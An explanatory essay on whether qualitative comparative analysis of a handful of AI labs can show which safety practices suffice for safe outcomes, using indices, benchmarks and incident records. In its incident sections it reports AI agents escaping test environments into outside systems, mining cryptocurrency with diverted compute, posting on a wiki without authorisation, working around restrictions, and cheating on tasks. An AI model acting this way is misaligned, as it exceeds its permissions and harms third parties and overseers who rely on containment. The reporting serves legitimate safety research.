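# Can a handful of AI labs show which combinations of safety practices are enough for safe outcomes?

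## Comparing cases as combinations of conditions

Social scientists use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to compare a small or medium number of cases. They describe each case as a combination of features and look for the combinations that occur with a particular result. Political scientists have used QCA to study why some democracies took part in the 2003 Iraq War and others did not, and researchers in public health, education and business management have since adopted it.

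AI governance raises a similar question: can comparing a small number of AI companies, or labs, show which sets of safety practices are enough for safe outcomes? Perhaps a dozen labs develop advanced general-purpose AI models, and their safety practices differ. Some let outsiders test a model before release, some give an internal body the power to stop a release, some monitor how a model behaves in internal use, and many combine these practices.

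The number of labs depends on the criteria for including them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for their most advanced models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, grades nine companies, which the institute chose mainly for the capability of their models. Only five companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

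No published QCA appears to have taken AI labs as its cases. The closest study, Sun and Chen's *Destined for Balance* (2025), compares eight states on income, research capacity and ethical risk to explain why some govern AI centrally while others spread the task among local authorities and private bodies. It found that rich states tend to decentralise if their research capacity is strong and centralise if it is weak. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) applies QCA to students who hide their use of AI. Comparative work on AI failures is also thin, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Whether QCA could work for labs therefore has to be judged from the method and the available evidence, without earlier results to consult.

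### Too many cases for narrative, too few for regression

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced QCA in *The Comparative Method* (1987). Ragin had trained in statistics and wanted to compare countries. The standard tool was regression, which estimates how much each variable contributes to a result when the others stay fixed. But there are few countries to compare, and Ragin's hypotheses were about causes that work only together.

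In the introduction to the book's 2014 edition, Ragin (2014) recalled an early study he did with Daniel Chirot of the Romanian peasant revolt of 1907. They found that the revolt's intensity in different places depended on the combination of peasant traditionalism and the spread of markets in agriculture. A regression can represent this combination by multiplying the two variables together. With three or more causes, this approach becomes fragile, because the products are so closely correlated with their components that the regression can hardly separate their effects, and researchers can often choose which effect to report. Ragin spent years trying to make these models more robust, then gave up.

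The older alternative was to study each case in depth and compare the cases in prose. This keeps the parts of a case together, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Nine cases make 36 pairs and fifty make 1,225, and Ragin (1987) complained that nobody can grasp so many paired comparisons at once. As a result, most comparative studies covered either a few cases or a large number. Ragin (2007) described the distribution of studies by number of cases as U-shaped, with very few in between.

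To address that gap, Ragin used Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, which engineers use to design switching circuits. It let him write each case as a whole combination of features and then simplify a list of such combinations by fixed rules.

The minimum number of cases is partly a matter of convention. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, put the method's usual range at 10 to 50 cases, but accept smaller studies if researchers adapt the procedure. Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, gives 12 or 15 as a workable minimum. Nine labs fall below both the usual range and the workable minimum, and twelve only just reach them.

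### Conditions, sets and the three operations

A case is the unit under comparison, here a lab. The outcome is the result to be explained, such as a year without a serious safety incident. A condition is a feature of the case, usually a safety practice when the cases are labs, that may help explain the outcome.

Each condition names a set to which a case can belong, unlike a variable in ordinary statistics. Rubinson and Ragin illustrate the difference with age. "Age" is a variable that can be measured from a date of birth alone, but to measure membership in the set "elderly people", a researcher must first decide who counts as elderly. Similarly, "amount of external testing" is a variable, while "labs with substantial external testing" is a set. A lab outside that set may still have some external testing, just as a person who isn't elderly isn't necessarily young.

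Ragin's 1987 version allowed only crisp sets, in which a case is either in (1) or out (0). In 2000 Ragin added fuzzy sets, in which membership can take any value from 0 to 1. A case above 0.5 is more in the set than out of it. In Rubinson and Ragin's example, everyone over 79 is fully in the set of elderly people, everyone under 60 is fully out, and people between those ages are partly in. A crisp set is a fuzzy set that allows only the values 0 and 1, and one study can use both kinds.

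Three operations build combinations out of single conditions:

- AND, written with a dot, requires both conditions. A case's membership in A·B is the lower of its two scores.
- OR, written with a plus sign, requires at least one. Membership in A + B is the higher of the two scores.
- NOT, written with a tilde, reverses a condition. Membership in ~A is 1 minus membership in A.

The plus sign means "or", not numerical addition. If either of two practices would keep a lab safe, a lab with both is safe, but no safer than a lab with only one.

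A lab that scores 0.8 on external testing and 0.4 on having a body that can halt a release scores 0.4 on the combination, because the combination takes the lower of the two scores. This rule assumes that strong testing does not make up for a weak power to halt. That is a substantive claim about how safety practices work, and a researcher who thinks one practice can partly compensate for another should hesitate before accepting it.

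QCA looks for sufficient combinations and necessary conditions. A combination is sufficient if the outcome is present whenever the combination is. A condition is necessary if it is present whenever the outcome is. Real data seldom fit either definition perfectly, so researchers also score how close the fit is.

### Three practices in twelve invented labs

This example uses twelve imaginary labs, invented data, and three practices: external testing before release (T), a body with the power to halt a release (P), and monitoring of the lab's internal use of its models (M). A lab counts as safe if it had no serious incident during the year.

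Three practices, each either present or absent, can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A truth table has one row for each combination, which lists the labs with that combination and their outcomes.

| T | P | M | Invented labs | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | C | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | D, E | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | F | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | G | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | H | No |
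| 0 | 0 | 1 | I, J | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | K, L | No |

Two rows are safe. The first has all three practices (T·P·M), and the second has testing and the power to halt but no internal monitoring (T·P·~M). Written as one statement, the table gives

T·P·M + T·P·~M → safe

The two combinations are identical except for M. Among labs with both T and P, monitoring was present in some and absent in others, and all of them were safe. M therefore makes no difference within this group, and it can go:

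T·P·M + T·P·~M = T·P·(M + ~M) = T·P

The step works because every lab either has monitoring or lacks it, so "M or not M" is always true and adds nothing. This leaves T·P → safe, which means that in these data, external testing together with a power to halt is sufficient for safe outcomes. QCA users call this step Boolean minimisation. With more conditions, a computer repeats it, comparing combinations two at a time and dropping whatever is redundant until it can reduce them no further. The procedure comes from electrical engineering. *The Logical Minimization*, a chapter of an online QCA textbook, explains that a circuit built from the simplest equivalent expression is cheaper and performs better.

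The reasoning resembles a controlled experiment, in which one factor varies while the others stay fixed, and its conclusion likewise applies only under those fixed conditions. M drops out only for labs that have both T and P. Comparing labs A, B and C doesn't show how much monitoring helps a lab that has no power to halt. The other rows settle that question here, since labs D and E had testing and monitoring and still suffered incidents.

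The six unsafe rows reduce in the same way. The four rows without P contain every possible mixture of T and M, so both drop out and leave ~P. The four rows without T likewise leave ~T. The result is ~T + ~P → not safe, which means that in this invented world, lacking either practice is enough for an incident. These conditions are the exact logical opposite of those in the first result only because all eight rows contain labs and no row contains both safe and unsafe ones. Real tables are rarely so complete, and rows without any cases raise a separate problem. Rubinson and Ragin advise analyzing the absence of an outcome separately, on the grounds that what prevents a result usually differs from what produces it.

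If lab C had suffered a serious incident, the second row would be unsafe, the first row would have no safe row to combine with, and the answer would become T·P·M. One incident at one lab would change the finding from "two practices are enough" to "all three were present wherever labs were safe". The result is this sensitive because the truth table gives every combination equal weight, however many cases it covers, as Thomann and Maggetti (2020) point out in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*. Lab C counts for as much as labs A and B together. In a field of nine or twelve labs, many rows will contain only one company.

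Fuzzy scores produce the same kind of table. A lab with 0.8 in T, 0.6 in P and 0.3 in M has a membership of 0.6 in T·P·~M, the lowest of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Its membership in every other row is 0.4 or less. If no score is exactly 0.5, each lab has a membership above 0.5 in only one row, and the researcher counts it as a case of that row.

### From choosing the cases to returning to them

Minimisation is mechanical, and much of the skill in a QCA lies in the other steps. Thomann and Maggetti distinguish QCA as a technique, meaning the truth table and its reduction, from QCA as a research approach, which also includes choosing cases, defining concepts and the work after the analysis. Methodologists disagree about aspects of both. Those who favour the original, case-oriented approach hold that the results' validity comes from close knowledge of the cases. The steps below follow Rubinson and Ragin,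 who warn against treating them as a recipe, since researchers often have to return to an earlier step to fix a problem in a later one.

**Choosing the cases.** The researcher first chooses the outcome to study, then looks for cases where it could plausibly have occurred or not. Knowledge of the field helps rule out irrelevant cases. For example, a start-up with no safety practices may have had no incidents simply because its model is too weak to do much harm. If it joined labs K and L in the bottom row of the table, it would count as evidence that a lab can be safe with no safety practices.

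Calibration turns raw evidence about a case into a degree of membership in a set. Mello advises researchers to tie the scores to outside standards, such as the United Nations poverty line for the set of poor countries, and not to mechanically use the average of the cases at hand. Researchers also need knowledge of the case to give the score meaning. To score P, for example, someone has to find out whether the body on the organisation chart can stop a release or only advise against one.

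Sometimes labs in the same row of the table have different outcomes. QCA users call this a contradiction and treat it as a reason to re-examine the cases. Suppose lab B had an incident and lab A, with the same three practices, did not. Perhaps lab B's halting body never met, in which case the code for P was wrong. Perhaps lab A also guarded its models against theft, and the table lacks a condition that matters. Or perhaps lab B was unlucky. Ragin's preferred remedy is to search for the missing condition. This is a strength of the method when the researcher learns something new about lab B, but it is also a weakness, because the researcher already knows which labs were safe, and with so few of them it is not hard to find some difference that removes the contradiction.

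**Minimising.** Software does the reduction. The researcher's knowledge enters mainly in deciding what to assume about combinations that no case displays.

A reduced combination describes the cases in the table. It can show that testing and a power to halt went together with safety, but not why. To find out why, Rubinson and Ragin advise researchers to return to individual cases and look for the mechanism. In lab C, for example, a researcher would check whether an outside tester found a dangerous flaw in the model and whether the halting body then delayed the release. If not, the pattern may have another source, such as a cautious management that adopted both practices and would have avoided trouble without them.

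Rubinson and Ragin demonstrated the method on interviews with 39 Mexican women whom US authorities had caught after an unauthorised border crossing and sent back. They examined which of the women intended to try again. Their first analysis used four conditions and found one sufficient combination: limited schooling, no job, strong ties to the United States and substantial experience of crossing. Almost all the women who fitted this description planned to return, but only six of the 39 fitted it strongly. The researchers then added two conditions about the difficulty of the last crossing, which produced several combinations that together covered more of the women. The new results also suggested that schooling and employment played the same role and might work better as a single condition.

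Those researchers could go back to long interviews with 39 people who had little reason to protect a corporate reputation. Outsiders who study AI labs have less evidence. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and a voluntary survey, which five of the nine companies it assessed answered, and it acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what the companies report. Resolving a contradiction between two labs might require knowing whether a body with the power to call a halt has ever used it, and a company can keep that private.

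## AI labs, their safety practices and their outcomes as data

A researcher running a QCA on AI labs has to score each lab's safety practices and its outcome. Scores for practices already exist, because labs publish a good deal about what they do and several groups compare the labs. Outcomes are much harder to score, and every available measure has serious flaws.

### Scores for safety practices

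The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which covers nine labs on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators are facts about a company, such as whether independent experts test its models before release or whether it has published a whistleblowing policy. Staff gathered evidence from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. The five labs that answered the institute's survey were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

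Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then gave each lab a letter grade for each domain, although not every expert graded every domain. A written scale described the grades in absolute terms. In risk assessment, for example, a C meant partial assessments with little external input, and an F meant no credible assessment. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades for each domain. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

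| Lab | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | B- | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C- | B- | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | F | D | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | D | C- | F | D- |
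| xAI | D- | D | F | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | F | F | F |

A high grade for current harms means a good record, not a lot of harm.

The index has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The complaint has some basis, because one current-harms indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards. A company that lets people download its best model largely gives up that control.

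In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI examined a single practice in more depth. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are policies explaining how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. Each framework was scored from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would reach 54%.

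The two groups rank the safety frameworks of the five labs they both assessed in almost the same order, except that Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind the better grade. The institute had borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, so people working from much the same material can disagree about which of two labs has the stronger framework. The assessments also have different dates. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic released a new version in February 2026, and one of the institute's reviewers criticised the company for retreating from its earlier commitment to pause development.

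Both sets of scores rest largely on what companies write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues warn that a lab may describe strong internal practices poorly or fail to follow an impressive policy. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. If a researcher uses these scores to code a lab as having a strong safety framework, but the lab behaves differently from what it wrote, the lab ends up in the wrong row of the truth table. With so few labs, one such error can change the result.

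### Four conditions and a stand-in outcome

The nine-lab table is a running example of how QCA works, not a finding about the labs. Four domains are the conditions: risk assessment (R), safety frameworks (S), governance (G) and information sharing (I). The current-harms grade stands in for the outcome. The grade a lab needs to count as having a practice is a separate choice, and changing it can change the answer.

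The example leaves out existential safety, which covers a lab's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six labs received an F and none did better than a D+. A condition can help explain differences between cases only if some cases have it and others lack it, and on any ordinary reading of these grades all nine labs lack adequate preparation. Counting anything above an F as a pass would create some variation, but it would separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the other six labs. Risk assessment already gives the same split if the cut-off is a C, so a column for existential safety would add no information.

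In the table, Meta has higher grades than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on all four conditions but a lower grade for current harms, a D- against their C-. This counts against the idea that better practices bring better outcomes. Meta's practices may not protect against the harms that reviewers had in mind, its billions of users may expose it to more scrutiny, or the grade may be a poor measure of safety. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the grade measures.

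### What could count as a safe outcome

The most important outcome is the absence of a catastrophe. No lab's model has yet caused a disaster on the scale that safety frameworks address, so all nine labs share this outcome. That makes it useless for QCA, because having a framework and lacking one would both count as sufficient for avoiding catastrophe, as would having or lacking any other practice.

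Standardised safety tests give each model they cover the same tasks, and the results differ between models. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results from four collections of tests. HELM Safety covers risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse under company policies and emerging regulation. TrustLLM also covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard includes tests of whether models lie under pressure and whether they refuse dangerous questions about virology. Meta's current model had no results in any of the four collections.

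| Lab | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) | Current-harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
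| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Mistral ranks last on all four tests, but the order of the other labs depends on the test. Z.ai has the best score on AIR-Bench and the third-worst on HELM Safety. Individual scores can also be unreliable. Google DeepMind's 0.87 on HELM Safety equals the average of four of the five component tests. Its model scored 0.00 on the fifth, a test of social bias, which may reflect a technical failure. Including that zero would lower the average to 0.70, and only Mistral would rank lower.

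The larger problem is that tests can miss the harm a product does. Google DeepMind and xAI score the same on three of the four collections, and xAI scores higher on the fourth. Yet Google DeepMind received a C for current harms and xAI an F. In early 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that it produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. A QCA that used test scores as the outcome would treat the two labs as about equally safe.

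### Counting reported incidents

Records of real harm seem to measure outcomes more directly, but they are less useful for comparing labs. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of AI failures, and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* classifies 1,600 of its incidents by cause, severity and type of harm. An older version of the MIT project, the *AI Incident Tracker*, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of the incidents. Among incidents involving the ten most-reported developers, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10%. OpenAI's count rose steeply in 2023, after ChatGPT's public launch. A popular product can harm more people and attracts more press coverage, so a raw count partly measures how widely people use a lab's models. Researchers would need comparable usage figures from every lab to correct for this.

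Companies know the most about their own failures but have little incentive to share what they know. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared record, but eight years later they largely have not. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

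The incidents are also hard to compare. In the record that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its reviewers, Mistral's entry concerns hackers who stole its source code, while OpenAI's includes lawsuits over deaths. Alibaba Cloud's entry describes an experimental agent that diverted computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency during training. Alibaba's own researchers reported that episode in a paper, and the company's record would have looked cleaner if they had not.

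Later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic show the same problem more clearly. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so without the review these incidents might never have been recorded.

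A much larger search by Anthropic brought the total to four such incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases in which Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company judged the impact minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details to protect their systems, so outsiders cannot easily check how severe each case was.

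OpenAI's record grew partly because outsiders investigated. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the same group had found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions.

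There is no settled rule for counting incidents. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six test runs, four of which hit the same company. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a single entry in a public incident monitor, covers breaches at several companies. The same events can give quite different totals depending on whether a researcher counts runs, victims or entries.

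Suppose two labs each have ten serious incidents in a year. The first monitors its agents closely, finds eight of the incidents and publishes them. The second does no monitoring, and a journalist uncovers one of its incidents. A researcher who counts a lab as safe if it has at most two known incidents would classify the first lab as unsafe and the second as safe. With enough labs like these, the researcher would conclude from the truth table that a lack of monitoring is sufficient for safety.

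A researcher could reduce the bias by counting only harms that become public without the lab's help, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits or abusive images that spread online. That count would still depend on how many people use a product, and it would exclude most of what happens inside a lab, where the July incidents began.

### Why the panel's grades are not independent

Expert grades avoid some of these counting problems, since a reviewer can allow for a lab's size or honesty. But the Future of Life Institute gave every reviewer all the evidence on both practices and harms. A reviewer who had just read about a lab's careful testing may have judged its incidents more leniently. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether reviewers who graded a lab's practices highly also graded its harms leniently.

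The domains also overlap in content. The nine indicators for current harms include watermarking, the privacy of user data and protection against the removal of safeguards. These are all practices, although the institute describes the domain as covering demonstrated outcomes, not commitments or processes. The incident indicator covers how a company responded as well as what went wrong. In discussing Anthropic's grade, a reviewer praised its "hard red lines" on domestic surveillance, which are commitments. Information sharing, one of the conditions, includes indicators for reporting serious incidents and for answering the institute's own survey. Some of the match between conditions and outcome therefore comes from how the domains were defined.

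Timing is also a problem, because a practice can only explain outcomes that come after it. The risk-assessment grade concerns each lab's current flagship model, while the harms go back as far as a 2024 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. That suit named Google as well as the chatbot company Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company that managed its own models. Testing a 2026 model could not have prevented the suicide. The evidence for the grades also stops on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July onwards.

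The reviewers gave at least some labs different grades in different areas, as the contrast between Meta and the two Chinese labs shows. So the grades contain some separate information about harms, but nobody outside the institute can tell how much. A purpose-built study could do better by having one group of reviewers score practices and another score outcomes a year later, with each group seeing only the evidence on what it scores.

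### Labs, lab-years, model releases or incidents

A researcher can get more than nine cases by choosing a smaller unit than the company, such as the lab-year, which treats each lab in each year as a separate case. Lab-years capture changes such as Anthropic's new safety policy, and they let a researcher compare one year's practices with the next year's outcomes. Some of the data already exist, because the institute has published four editions of its index since 2024.

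Labs change slowly, though, so a second year of data on the same company often adds little to the first. Of the eight labs that appeared in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, three kept the same overall grade and three moved by a single step, such as from a D to a D+. Only xAI and DeepSeek moved further, from a D to an F. The outcome measure also changed in 2026, when the institute added major incidents and military use to the current-harms domain, so older grades do not measure quite the same thing.

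There are more model releases than labs. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contains 78 reports on individual models and results from 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Two Google DeepMind models with reports dated six days apart in November 2026 cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. Two OpenAI models from the same month cheated in 0.8% and 1.1%.

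A company's governance is unlikely to change much in six days, so it cannot explain why one Google DeepMind model cheated more than twice as often as the other. To explain the difference, a researcher would need conditions that vary from release to release, such as how long outsiders had to test each model. The extra cases add almost no evidence about company-wide practices. If nine labs had made all 78 models and kept their practices unchanged, all of a lab's models would fall in the same row of the truth table, so the 78 cases would fill at most nine rows. The result would look better supported even though the evidence still came from the same nine companies.

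METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping and deception. Researchers could use such a list to study which circumstances turn a minor incident into a severe one. The list cannot show what keeps a lab safe, because it contains only failures, and a test of sufficiency also needs cases where nothing went wrong. Records of near misses would help, since they cover events that could have caused harm but didn't.

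Incidents can also share a cause. All four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and in the three that the company described in July, the models had internet access by mistake. Counting them as four separate failures of Anthropic's practices would overstate the evidence.

Even whole companies are not fully independent cases. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that labs' policies commonly include tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of the model, safeguards on deployment and conditions for halting development. This similarity may have arisen because many labs made the same public commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, rather than because they copied one another. But labs can also learn from each other, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk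 Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how members decide which risks to cover and where to set their thresholds.

Competition also links the labs. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI had made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. If one lab drops a safeguard, another may follow, and a researcher would then count what was really one decision as two cases. Labs can also influence each other for the better, as when OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. QCA treats each lab as separate evidence that a combination works or fails, but nine companies provide fewer than nine separate tests when they adopt practices together.

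### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reporting could reduce the disadvantage to labs that openly disclose incidents, because labs that prefer to stay silent would have to disclose the same kinds of incident. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China requires companies to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state.

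The European and Californian rules apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases, as McGregor notes. The infrastructure for collecting and sharing the data at scale does not yet exist. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events like the OpenAI agents' posts on the wiki. OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for reporting such cases.

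These laws should eventually give a QCA a small number of serious incidents that every covered lab had to report under the same definition. They may improve the data on conditions, which here are the labs' safety practices, more than the data on outcomes. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies, describes three regulatory frameworks that require developers to report the risks of using their own models internally and the safeguards they have in place. If regulators let researchers read these reports, researchers would have a common basis for scoring practices that companies now describe in very different ways. Both kinds of reporting still require monitoring, since a lab can report only the incidents it has noticed.

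## What a few cases can establish about sufficiency and necessity

Even if researchers solved these data problems and scored every lab correctly, a handful of labs would support only modest claims about which practices are sufficient for safety and which are necessary. The strength of those claims depends on exactly what "sufficient" and "necessary" mean and on how many labs provide evidence about each claim.

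### Two subset relations

If a practice or combination of practices X is sufficient for an outcome Y, every case with X also has Y. If X is necessary for Y, every case with Y also has X. In Rubinson and Ragin's example, HIV infection is necessary for AIDS, since everyone with AIDS has HIV, but it is not sufficient, because many people with HIV never develop AIDS.

One contrary case refutes a strict claim that a practice is sufficient or necessary for safety. The practice is not sufficient if a lab that has it still suffers an incident, and it is not necessary if a lab stays safe without it.

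Sufficiency and necessity both differ from correlation. Ragin's *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) illustrates this with the theory that democracies almost never go to war with each other. Other pairs of countries may also be at peace, for many different reasons, so the correlation between being a democratic pair and being at peace is weak. That does not count against the theory, because a sufficient condition need not be the only way to reach an outcome.

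Saying that a practice is sufficient or necessary for safety also differs from saying that it makes safety more likely. Regression relies on this probabilistic idea of a cause, as Dul (2026) explains in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*. If 90% of labs with external testing are safe and only 50% of labs without it are, testing is associated with a higher chance of safety but is not sufficient, because one in ten labs that test still has an incident. If every lab is safe whether or not it tests, testing is sufficient by definition but does not raise the chance of safety.

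### Consistency and coverage

Consistency is a score for how closely the data fit. With yes-or-no scores, the consistency of a sufficient combination is the share of cases with the combination that also have the outcome. Its coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the combination.

The nine-lab table can illustrate both. Suppose a C- or better counts as having a practice, and a C- or better for current harms counts as a good record. Five labs then have a good record: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Four have an adequate safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Three of those four have a good record, so the consistency of safety frameworks is 3/4, or 0.75. Those three are among the five labs with a good record, so coverage is 3/5, or 0.60. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adequate risk assessment, and all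 three have a good record, so its consistency is 1.00 and its coverage is also 0.60.

Fuzzy scores need more general formulas:

consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

X and Y are now each case's degrees of membership in the two sets, and Σ sums over all the cases. The top line measures the overlap between the sets. If every score is 0 or 1, the formulas give the same shares as before.

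Under the consistency formula, a wide miss lowers the score much more than a near miss does. In one of Ragin's invented examples, twelve countries have memberships in a condition that add up to 5.0, and eleven of them fit a claim of sufficiency perfectly. If the twelfth scores 1.0 on the condition and 0.9 on the outcome, consistency is 4.9/5.0, or 0.98. If it scores 0.3 on the outcome, consistency falls to 4.3/5.0, or 0.86.

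By convention, a combination needs a consistency of at least 0.75 to count as sufficient. Rohlfing (2020), in *The choice between crisp and fuzzy sets in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, recalculated 267 truth-table rows from ten published studies, once with fuzzy scores and once with yes-or-no scores. Eighty-six rows met the threshold only with fuzzy scores, and four met it only with yes-or-no scores, so the result depended on the type of score for about a third of the rows.

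A combination can also have high consistency because it describes very few cases. Ragin points out that Americans with excellent school records, high test scores, rich and educated parents and Ivy League degrees may all avoid poverty, but they are a tiny share of the people who do. Among nine labs, a researcher can describe any one lab in enough detail that no other lab fits. If that lab has a good record, the description will be perfectly consistent, but its coverage will be limited to that one company.

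For necessity, the two formulas swap roles:

| Formula | If X is sufficient for Y | If X is necessary for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X | consistency | coverage |
| Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y | coverage | consistency |

Safety frameworks therefore have a consistency of only 0.60 as a necessary condition, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have good records without adequate frameworks. Consistency and coverage are easy to confuse because their arithmetic is identical, so Ragin advises researchers to establish that a relation is consistent before they calculate its coverage.

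### Explaining failure separately from success

If more testing correlates with more safety, less testing correlates with less safety. Set relations lack this symmetry. In the nine-lab table, every lab with adequate risk assessment has a good record, but only four of the six labs without it have a bad one.

A sufficient condition for success implies a necessary condition for failure. If X is sufficient for Y, every case without Y must also lack X, so the absence of X is necessary for the absence of Y. The four labs with a bad record fit this pattern, since all of them lack adequate risk assessment. But the absence of X need not be sufficient for the absence of Y, because something other than X may also produce Y.

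*Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online QCA textbook, uses democracy as an example. Some minimum of economic development may be necessary for democracy, but some well-developed countries are not democracies. A lack of development is therefore not necessary for a lack of democracy, and a researcher has to explain dictatorships in some other way.

Labs can fail for reasons largely unrelated to what keeps other labs safe, such as the mistaken internet access in Anthropic's tests. A researcher who studies incidents therefore needs to choose conditions that explain them, rather than just reversing the conditions for safety.

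### Relations that hold trivially

Some relations hold perfectly only because one of the sets contains every case. Every practice looks sufficient for an outcome that all labs share, such as the absence of a catastrophe. If every lab has a practice, that practice looks necessary for any outcome the researcher chooses. Ragin gives the example that almost all heroin addicts once drank milk, although drinking milk does not lead to heroin addiction.

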